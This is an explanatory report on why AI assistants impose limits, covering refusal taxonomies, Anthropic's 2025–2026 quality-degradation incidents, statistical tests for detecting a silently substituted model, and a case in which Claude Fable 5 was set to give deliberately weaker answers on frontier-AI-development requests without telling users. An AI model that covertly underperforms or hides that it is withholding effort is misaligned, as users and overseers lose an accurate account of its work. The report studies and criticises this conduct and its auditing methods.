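# Disclosing whether a limit on an AI product has a technical, safety or commercial reason

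## What kinds of reason can lie behind a limit on an AI product?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce answers, computer code and other writing. People use them through a chat window, tools for programmers, or other businesses' products. An assistant has a limit when it delivers less than it could, or less than the user had reason to expect. It might decline a request, give a weaker answer than before, or stop until the evening because the user has reached a cap. A feature might also be available only on a more expensive plan. A refusal is one kind of limit, in which the response does not carry out the request.

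Companies explain some limits and not others. The explanations appear in product notices, help pages, system cards (documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release) and postmortems (published accounts of what caused a failure and how the company fixed it). A user who meets an unexplained limit has to guess the cause to know how to respond. Waiting helps if the servers are overloaded, but not if the limit is a safety rule or the feature requires a more expensive subscription.

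### Technical, safety and commercial reasons

A limit has a technical reason when the system cannot do the task, or when a fault or a shortage of computing capacity prevents it. For example, someone who pastes years of email into one conversation may exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Anthropic says the context window on its paid plans is up to a million tokens (word fragments) for the newest models and 200,000 or 500,000 for others.

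A limit has a safety reason when the company is trying to prevent harm by restricting something the system could do. For example, if someone asks Claude Opus 5 for code that exploits a security hole, the request may go to an older, less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

A limit has a commercial reason when the company sets it to save money, sell a higher tier or protect itself from competitors. For example, ChatGPT's free plan offers only GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family. GPT-5.6 Sol comes with the Plus plan and above, according to OpenAI's December 2026 guide, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

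Researchers who classify refusals have mostly not used a commercial category. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted refusals from public training data into 16 categories under the headings "cannot" and "should not", none of them commercial. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified refusals by whether they gave no rationale or cited lack of capacity, policy or ethics. Their "policy" class covers any rule set by the provider, so it would include both refusals that protect the business and refusals that prevent harm. The lack of a commercial category is understandable because Li and colleagues tested 16 models with 200 harmful prompts, and such prompts seldom trigger a commercial rule. Many commercial limits are also caps or missing menu options rather than refusals.

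Legal duties fit this scheme badly. A model that declines to print the full text of a new novel protects the author and also spares its maker a lawsuit, and the company may have been legally required to set that limit. The two taxonomies classify such cases differently. Von Recum and colleagues made legal compliance its own category, with contents that vary by jurisdiction, while Li and colleagues put the risk of breaking the law under ethics. Knowing that a law requires a limit tells us who decided on it, but not what the law is for.

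The company that made a model may not know why another business has restricted it. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of how Anthropic wants its model to behave, the company uses "operators" to mean those who build products on Claude. It wants Claude to follow an operator's restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even if unstated. Its example is an airline that forbids its customer service bot to discuss the weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline does not want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays. The passenger may be unable to see the instruction, and only the airline knows the reason for certain.

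### The path of one request

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant why a login page fails a security test. The request goes through roughly eight steps, though their order varies between products.

The account and its plan come first because they determine which models and settings are available. The reasons for limits at this step are mostly commercial. For example, ChatGPT Plus subscribers can choose High thinking but not Extra High. Some limits are there for safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs that loosen some of these for vetted security professionals. Next comes the usage quota, which can have commercial, technical and safety reasons. OpenAI gave free users all three in a help page for GPT-5.5, since superseded, which said their limits could depend on "market, system conditions, abuse-prevention guardrails, and individual usage".

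The product then places the company's own instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the developer's message. The system prompt can set the tone, limit the length of responses or rule out topics, and each line may be there for any kind of reason.

After that, a classifier, which is a separate automated check, flags the request if it resembles something forbidden. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the classifiers also cover memory, files, web results and material from connected apps, so an old attack log in the project folder could trigger one even though the developer didn't type it. The rule exists for safety, but applying it to this harmless request is a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security work can trigger the check.

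When a product chooses which model will answer, it may pass a flagged request to a less capable one, which is known as fallback. Anthropic marks these switches with a notice, although it once hid a restriction in its model Claude Fable 5. A quota rule may also switch a developer who has used up an allowance to another model. The software that picks the model can also break, as it did at OpenAI in August 2025, when GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" for part of a day, according to a company update that Willison (2025) reproduced.

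Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation the model uses to think before it answers. More effort generally improves the answer but takes longer and costs more, so a low setting can have a technical reason, a commercial one or both. The model may also fail to find the bug because it lacks the skill or the information, or because it was trained to decline such requests for safety reasons.

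Finally, OpenAI's extra safety checks on the output can delay an answer or replace it with a message that the content can't be shown. If an account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily run the checks on everything the account sends to certain models. A slow reply to a question about a spreadsheet formula can therefore have a safety reason, though most people would assume the servers were busy.

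### One shallow answer, six causes

A week later, the developer asks the same assistant a very similar question and gets a four-line patch, although last week's answer was a page long and included an explanation and a test. At least six things could explain the difference.

| What happened | Kind of reason |
|---|---|
| A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning from the session | Technical |
| The company lowered the default reasoning effort, to shorten waits and save computation | Mixed: technical and commercial |
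| The company added an instruction to keep answers short, to save on output | Commercial |
| A classifier flagged a file in the project, and a less capable model answered | Safety |
| The developer had used up the allowance for the stronger model | Commercial, often with a shortage of capacity behind it |
| The developer's employer redirected reasoning requests to a smaller model, to save credits | Commercial, but the employer's and not the AI company's |

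The patch is the same four lines in every case. Causes similar to the first three have affected real products. In March and April 2026, a lower default effort, a bug and a length cap affected Anthropic's coding tool, each on its own schedule and for different groups of users. Anthropic wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". Anthropic said it lowered the effort because of long waits and added the cap because the model was wordy; the motive of saving money comes from the imagined developer's case. Similar to the last row, OpenAI has let administrators of business accounts send automatically routed reasoning requests to a smaller model that uses no credits.

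A company can use notices to distinguish some of these causes, but it can't post one about a bug it doesn't know about. Anthropic, for example, labels a fallback answer with the name of the model that wrote it, and it announced the lower default effort inside the product.

### Mixed reasons and scarce computing

A limit has a mixed reason when two or more kinds of reason support it. One of Anthropic's classifiers is an example. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's page for developers, describes reason codes, which are short machine-readable labels such as "cyber" or "bio" that can accompany a refusal and indicate why a request was stopped. The code "frontier_llm" covers requests that could help to develop competing AI models, and Anthropic cites its commercial terms as the reason. Yet Anthropic calls all these checks safety classifiers, and its help page for ordinary users lists the check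 on frontier model development alongside cybersecurity and biology, without mentioning competitors. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company may worry about a rival's sales and about what the rival's model could do. Checks against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, could also have both kinds of reason, because the copy competes with the original and may lack its safeguards.

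Usage caps mix technical and commercial reasons. A company has a fixed number of chips on any given day, and when they can't serve every request, it makes a commercial choice about who waits. The Stack reported that in August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an order of priority: existing paying ChatGPT users first, then business customers up to the capacity already promised to them, then better quality for the free tier. A year later OpenAI restored a five-hour cap on its work and coding tools to manage its computing resources. Gangwar (2026) noted in *Bad news* that the cap applied to Plus subscribers but not to those on the more expensive Pro plan.

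Serving paying customers first when computing capacity is short is a commercial choice, but it can be fair, since the company is also keeping a promise to those customers. The shortage can also be real. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September 2026 because demand for its model Astra was straining the system. A company that had invented a shortage to sell upgrades would hardly turn those buyers away. Over a year or two, technical and commercial reasons become harder to separate, because a company's capacity depends partly on how much it decides to spend.

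### A counterfactual test

One way to identify the reason for a limit is to ask whether the limit would remain if the risk disappeared, if computing were free, or if there were no competitors. The restriction on exploit code would have no purpose if exploits did no damage, so its reason is safety. For the "frontier_llm" check, the question about competitors is the most informative. If Anthropic would keep the check even without competitors, then safety is a reason for it independent of competition.

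An increase in computing capacity can roughly test whether scarcity explains a limit. In May 2026 Anthropic signed a deal for the whole capacity of a SpaceX data center, doubled the five-hour limits of its coding tool for most paid plans and ended the reductions at peak hours. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that trouble meeting developers' needs had led to aggressive caps. So scarcity explained a good part of those limits, though not necessarily all of them, because computing still wasn't free and some caps remained.

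The three questions cannot always identify the reason for a limit. Free computing would remove both the shortage and the expense, so asking about it cannot separate a technical reason from a wish to save money. It also helps to check whether paying lifts the limit. Anthropic says it may adjust usage limits to manage capacity, but an upgrade raises a subscriber's limits at once, which means the system could have served that person all along for more money. Some limits might also remain in all three imagined cases. The model missing from the free plan might well stay missing even without risks, computing costs or rivals, because its absence gives people a reason to upgrade.

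A limit may have two reasons, each enough to keep it in place. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a text-only model for a graphic image, which the model cannot produce and the content policy forbids. The model would still refuse if either obstacle were removed, so a test that removes one reason at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Also asking whether each reason would support the limit alone avoids this mistake.

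Users can seldom answer such questions, because the answers depend on what the company would do. The test is more useful for checking a reason the company has given. A company that cites safety alone implies it would lift the limit if the danger went away.

### Why the kind of reason matters to a user

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse automation, as when a ship's crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours. Too little leads them to reject automation that works. With a commercial product, the maker's conduct also matters, so calibrated trust here means trust that matches how both the system and its maker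 behave.

Lee and See found three bases for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, including whether they mean the user well.

The developer with the four-line patch should draw a different lesson depending on whether the cause concerns the tool's performance, process or purpose. A bug affects performance, so this week's code needs closer checking, but a repair should restore the old quality. A classifier is part of the tool's process. It applies a rule that will probably work the same way tomorrow, and work outside the rule deserves as much trust as before. If the company shortened the answer to save money, the cause concerns purpose. The assistant could have done better and its maker chose otherwise, so the developer has reason to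 wonder about other answers where the company could save money without users noticing. Without an explanation, the developer can't tell which lesson applies and may trust the whole product less because of a fault in one part. That trust would lack what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning that it would not distinguish between the system's separate functions.

Lee and See also report that trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone, and that a mismatch between a manager's stated intentions and actions is especially damaging. These findings come from research on relationships between people, so applying them to software companies is an analogy, though a reasonable one. Lee and See also describe how people can infer how a system works from what it does, and then infer what its designers intended. The Decoder reported that some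 ChatGPT users did this in 2025, when they saw automatic routing between models and suspected that OpenAI was steering costly requests toward cheaper models.

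## Were users right when they said models had been secretly made worse?

Users were right that quality had fallen in two well-documented cases: Anthropic's Claude in late summer 2025 and its coding tool, Claude Code, in spring 2026. The company traced the 2025 decline to three infrastructure bugs and the 2026 decline to one bug and two deliberate changes. Many users also suspected that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power. The evidence is against this for 2025 but doesn't rule it out for part of the 2026 decline.

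### Three bugs in August and September 2025

By late August 2025, developers were sharing examples of broken and contradictory output from Claude on Reddit, X and YouTube. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling its models or had quietly changed them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic first reported a fault that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two more bugs in its September 9 entry. One degraded "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5, and the other affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26. Anthropic wrote that it had fixed both and that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand.

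The full postmortem followed on September 17 and covered three bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarized. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some answers with odd characters or broken code. It affected the two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. The third bug was in a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip. It disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens, so Haiku 3.5 gave worse answers for almost two weeks.

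"A small percentage" and 16% can both be accurate, because the first figure covers a month and the second covers a single hour. But during that hour, a coding session with dozens of requests could have hit the fault several times.

Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the bugs at first. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports didn't point to one cause. Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, saw a simpler problem in the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its outputs. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive evaluations in more places and to build better tools for investigating users' reports while protecting users' privacy.

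The company also answered the suspicion: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't check this, since the servers and logs belong to Anthropic. Users also had some reason for the suspicion. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged that the company had capacity problems through much of July and August. But the three bugs, which count as technical reasons, fit the company's account better, because putting stray characters into answers saves no computing power.

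### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The next wave of complaints grew through March and early April 2026. VentureBeat reported that some users called the decline "AI shrinkflation", meaning they were paying the same price for a weaker product. Others suspected that Anthropic was diverting computing power to Mythos, a more powerful model it was testing. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* reported that Anthropic denied any link to Mythos or to a shortage of computing power.

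Anthropic's explanation changed over those weeks. At first, its staff pointed to settings users could adjust and to changes recorded in the changelog, the running list of updates. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, wrote that the early communications implied nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem naming three changes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, the interface through which other companies' programs use Claude.

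| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect according to Anthropic | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, much shorter waits | Deliberate trade-off: technical, perhaps also commercial |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools; no figure published | Technical |
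| Instruction to keep final answers to 100 words and text between tool calls to 25 | April 16 to April 20 | 3% drop in one evaluation, for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Deliberate product choice, perhaps also commercial |

Anthropic lowered the effort because waits were sometimes so long that the screen appeared frozen. Long reasoning also used up customers' allowances. The company redesigned the notices and controls to make the effort setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. It later called lowering the effort "the wrong tradeoff".

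The bug came from an attempt to save tokens. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer to it at the next step. Anthropic stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache no longer held a session's text, so resuming the session meant processing all of it again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back. The code instead deleted it on every later turn, sometimes in the middle of a task. As Claude kept working, it had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

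Code reviews, automated tests and staff use failed to reveal the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Many staff also used test versions of the product instead of the public one. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the cause. The company had tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing a decline. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

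The limit on length is hard to classify as technical, safety or commercial, because how much a model should write is a product design question, though shorter answers also cost less to produce.

### The AMD engineer's analysis

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chipmaker AMD's AI group. On April 2 she posted an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that nobody could trust Claude with complex engineering any more. She estimated that the depth of its reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Claude had also moved from researching a problem first to editing first, and the average number of times it read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times.

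Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and Hacker News (as bcherny). He argued that the 67% figure probably reflected a change to the display. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning, and the session files on a user's computer no longer contained it, so an analysis of those files would find less reasoning even if the model did as much as before. He added that two real changes could have had an effect. Since February 9, Opus 4.6 had used "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets the amount of reasoning for each step instead of working to a fixed budget. The lower default effort followed in early March.

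Cherny's objection weakens the estimate of reasoning depth, but it doesn't explain the fall in code reading. Hiding the reasoning on screen can't change how many files a model opens before it edits one. The analysis has other weaknesses, though, because it covers one team's work and Claude itself wrote the report, as PC Gamer pointed out in *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*.

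Laurenzo placed the start of the decline in February, but the earliest change in the postmortem dates from March 4. Adaptive thinking is the obvious candidate to explain the earlier decline. In the same Hacker News discussion, another user gave Cherny the records of five sessions. Cherny found that all five had run at high effort, so the new default hadn't caused the problems. He also found that Claude had done no reasoning in the steps where it invented facts, such as a version number, while the steps with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off and said his team was investigating. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but the user who had sent the records still got poor results. Anthropic did not mention adaptive thinking in the postmortem, so the cause of any decline in February remains unclear.

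### Which accusations held up?

Users were right that quality had fallen. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not to blame. Some complaints may have arisen because people notice more flaws in a tool as they get used to it, but that can't explain a bug that Anthropic found in its own code.

How far quality fell is much less certain. Nolan reported that the security company TrustedSec had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Anthropic's 3% figure covers only the effect of the length limit in a single evaluation, so it doesn't contradict TrustedSec's. Nolan also cited tests in which the newest model, Opus 4.7, introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is weak evidence that either got worse.

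Whether the company knew depends on the change. Anthropic knew about the lower effort because it had made that decision and its own tests had shown a small loss. But it didn't keep the change secret. A dialog in Claude Code explained it, and the changelog listed it. Many people still missed the notice. One commenter on Hacker News learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and lost about a day of work. Some paying customers could do little even if they knew, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that Pro subscribers couldn't change the effort level in Cowork or in the desktop version of Claude.

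There is no sign that Anthropic knew about the caching bug and concealed it. It had been looking into complaints since early March, but when Cherny answered Laurenzo in early April, he mentioned only the deliberate changes while the bug was still active. Users affected by the bug could reasonably feel that the company was dismissing them. The length limit is an intermediate case, because Anthropic wrote the instruction but didn't expect it to harm the code. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) said the company should at least tell users when the system prompt has changed.

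The remaining accusation is that Anthropic wanted to save computing power. This fails for the bug, because each deletion meant that the cache no longer matched the conversation, so the servers had to process more text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out so quickly. Anthropic said the intended deletion was meant to speed up responses and lower costs for users who resumed a session, while a commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that "latency" was an excuse for spending as little as possible on idle sessions. This case is harder to judge because both motives would lead to the same design.

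The case that Anthropic was economizing is strongest for the effort setting. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and in late March it made session allowances run out faster at those hours. Cherny described medium effort as the best trade-off between intelligence and "latency/cost". The way Anthropic restored high effort may also reflect this motive. According to VentureBeat, the April 7 changelog entry covered customers using the API or cloud platforms and those on Team and Enterprise plans. That list omits individual subscribers, who pay a flat fee, so extra reasoning for them costs Anthropic money without bringing any in. By April 23 the higher defaults applied to everyone.

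On the other side, users really had complained about long waits, and less reasoning made each customer's allowance last longer. Anthropic also restored high effort before its deal for the SpaceX data center in May. Restoring it that early would have been difficult if the shortage had forced the change. Users neither proved nor disproved this accusation, and only the company's records of why it chose medium effort could settle it.

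Two other complaints remain unresolved. Users on Reddit found that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only detailed logs show when this happens. Anthropic did not address this in the postmortem. Another user reported that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. This is one person's finding, and that person may have mistaken other instructions about brevity for the removed ones.

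### Lost ability or changed behavior?

A 2023 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how easily a test can mislead. Users had complained for weeks that the model was getting worse. In July, Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, denied that the company had made it "dumber" and suggested that heavier use made people notice more flaws. Days later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published a comparison of the March and June versions. GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing from 52% to 10%.

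The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these figures showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so a test of composite numbers would have made the June version look better. The June version also added formatting marks around its code. These marks stopped the code from running as written, but the comparison had not checked whether the code itself was correct.

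Chen and his coauthors later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. So the ability might have been intact, but the same prompt no longer brought it out.

That is still a loss for someone whose software depends on a prompt. The distinction matters because the remedies may differ. In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users could get the longer reasoning back by changing a setting, which they couldn't have done if Anthropic had replaced the model with a weaker one.

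### Repeated benchmark runs

Giving a product the same tasks every day can replace impressions with evidence. The company MarginLab does this with Claude Code, using a set of programming tasks called SWE-Bench-Pro. In early 2026 the Hacker News user qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month.

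Small changes take many tasks to detect. Suppose a tracker runs 50 tasks a day and Claude solves about half. The daily result has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Over a month of 1,500 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points. The length limit in Claude Code lasted four days, long enough for 200 tasks and a margin of about 7 points, so this tracker would probably have missed a drop of 3 points.

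The most widely shared benchmark result that spring was even weaker evidence. On April 12 the operators of BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and from second place to tenth, and called the model "nerfed". Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the earlier run had six tasks and the later one had 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, VentureBeat reported.

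### Statistical tests for a substituted model

Benchmarks measure whether a service got worse, while other tests check whether it is still running the same model. Much of this research concerns companies that host other developers' models, because they can save money by quietly running a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor measures whether answers from different sets resemble each other less than answers from the same set, then repeatedly shuffles all the answers between the sets to see how often chance alone produces so large a gap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this and several other methods against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Mixing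 about 20% of answers from a quantized model into the real ones was enough to defeat the equality test.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, looked for a method that a dishonest provider would find harder to recognize. For each of many ordinary prompts, the auditor requests one answer from the service and generates many from a trusted copy of the model. A scoring rule then ranks the service's answer among the others. If the models are identical, the answer is as likely to land in the top tenth as in any other tenth. Ranks that cluster at one end indicate that the models differ. The test detected substitutions better than the two methods they compared it with, but it needs a local copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for Claude or OpenAI's closed GPT models.

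An outsider can check a closed model for changes by comparing its current outputs with its past ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely, which they call border inputs. At a low temperature, the setting that controls randomness, the responses to these prompts are very sensitive to small changes in the model. The odds between the two tokens are e^(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. With equal scores, each token appears half the time. If T is 0.01 and a tiny change to the model makes d equal to 0.05, the odds become e^5, or about 148 to 1, and one token almost never appears. They tried the method on 131 services and found that it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier tests of its kind.

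Monitoring is even more sensitive when a service reveals the probability of each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that detects a single step of additional training using one token of input and one of output. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that OpenAI revealed these probabilities but Anthropic did not.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
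| Asking the model what it is | A different family of models | Size and precision; a hidden instruction can also change the answer |
| Software trained to recognize a model's style | Different families (about 98% accuracy) and sizes (about 80%) | Quantized copies (about 50%, no better than guessing) |
| Benchmark scores | A clearly weaker model | Most quantized copies, and providers that recognize the questions |
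| Model equality test | Full replacement of some large models by quantized copies | Most quantized copies of small models, and partial substitution |
| Rank-based test | Quantization, hidden prompts, retraining, a different model | Closed models, because it needs a trusted copy |
| Border inputs | Small changes of any origin | Changes made before monitoring began, and whether answers got worse |
| Token probabilities | Very small changes to a model | Services that withhold the probabilities |
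| Secure hardware that certifies which model is running | Substitution, even by a dishonest provider | Services whose provider has not adopted it |

A negative result proves little with most of these methods. *Real Money, Fake Models*, a 2026 audit of unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models, found that two models from one reseller differed measurably from the official versions. It cautions that passing the equality test doesn't prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

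These tests would have had mixed success in detecting Anthropic's faults. The routing error of 2025 affected at most 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in any hour, which resembles the partial substitution that the equality test failed to detect. Continuous monitoring has a better chance of catching a fault that comes and goes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes sending a fixed set of prompts repeatedly and adding up the evidence over time. In the spring of 2026, even a perfect test of the API would have missed the changes, because they were in Claude Code. A test would have had to run Claude Code itself, and leave a session idle for an hour to trigger the caching bug.

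Companies could make such checks easier. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested for safety. Six have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict use by competitors in ways that could cover benchmarking. The obstacle isn't purely technical, because Replicate, which hosts models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents. An auditor can use that code to confirm later that the version hasn't changed. The paper also proposes that providers log every change to system prompts, routing and computation budgets within a fixed period. Such a log would have given Claude Code users the dates of the new effort setting and the length limit, but it wouldn't have included a bug that Anthropic hadn't yet found.

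## What happened when Anthropic hid a restriction in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Anthropic set up a new model, Claude Fable 5, to give deliberately weaker answers to certain requests without telling the people who made them. Within about two days it ended the secrecy but kept a restriction on the same requests. Users had suspected something like this before, but the bugs that made Claude worse in 2025 were accidents, and Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in Claude Code.

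### The release and page 13 of the system card

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The model has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had decided less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were enough for such a model. The launch post described new safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time.

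A fourth safeguard appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. Fable would answer these requests less effectively instead of passing them to another model, and users would not see the safeguard at work. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

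The company named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model, or a small addition to it. Anthropic gave no example of a weakened answer, so outsiders couldn't tell whether to expect vaguer advice, slower code or errors. It did write that Claude would "still respond helpfully".

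| | Cybersecurity and biology, at launch | AI development, at launch | AI development, after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers a flagged request in the app | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Opus 4.8 |
| What the user sees | A notice | Nothing | A notice |
| False alarms | Common, according to users | Very few, according to Anthropic | More than before, according to Anthropic |

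### Reaction and reversal

In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the blogger Willison (2026) credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage. Criticism spread within hours of the release. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed policies and from safety experts who usually agree with the company.

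Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. The company apologized and called its earlier choice "the wrong tradeoff", the same words it had used about the effort setting in April. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

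On June 11 Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) and listed the changes at the front. The new version describes the visible fallback and keeps some information about the hidden safeguard in a section on model welfare, which considers whether Claude may have interests. Early prototypes of the safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

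### Was the reason safety or competition?

Anthropic gave two reasons in the original passage. The first was a safety concern. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but lack comparable safeguards. It cited recent models' ability to accelerate their own development, but said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. The second reason was that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic connected the two by arguing that a technical barrier would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the terms.

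Anthropic gave a third reason when it reversed the decision. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the safeguards protected the lead of the US and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them. Protecting that lead is a safety reason if the aim is to prevent harm by hostile states, but it also protects American companies' market position.

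The counterfactual test gives a mixed result. If every rival had safeguards as good as Anthropic's, the danger would vanish, but the terms would still prohibit competing use, so the company would still have a reason to restrict it. However, a ban on competing use was not new, and Willison believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced a silent intervention to enforce one. This suggests that the ban alone had not been enough reason to intervene silently. But it is weak evidence for a safety motive, because a more capable model is both more dangerous in a rival's hands and more valuable to the rival.

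The safeguard could affect even university researchers, who are unlikely to take sales from Anthropic, because it depended on the subject of a request and not on who sent it. A fear of faster AI development explains that better than a fear of lost customers. But a company worried only about unsafe developers could make exceptions for trustworthy ones. Anthropic was setting up such exceptions for vetted biology researchers, but it mentioned none when it described the AI development safeguard.

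Anthropic's own measurements complicate the safety reason. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained, dramatic acceleration of its progress. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noticed a tension between this finding and the restriction. The two are compatible, because Anthropic was looking for a doubling in the pace of progress and a smaller speedup could still be worrying. But the revised section on the safeguard no longer mentions models accelerating their own development, and the list of changes doesn't include the deletion. The heading of the model welfare section calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards".

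The restriction therefore had a mixed reason. Outsiders can't determine whether Anthropic would have imposed it for safety alone.

### How critics read the motive

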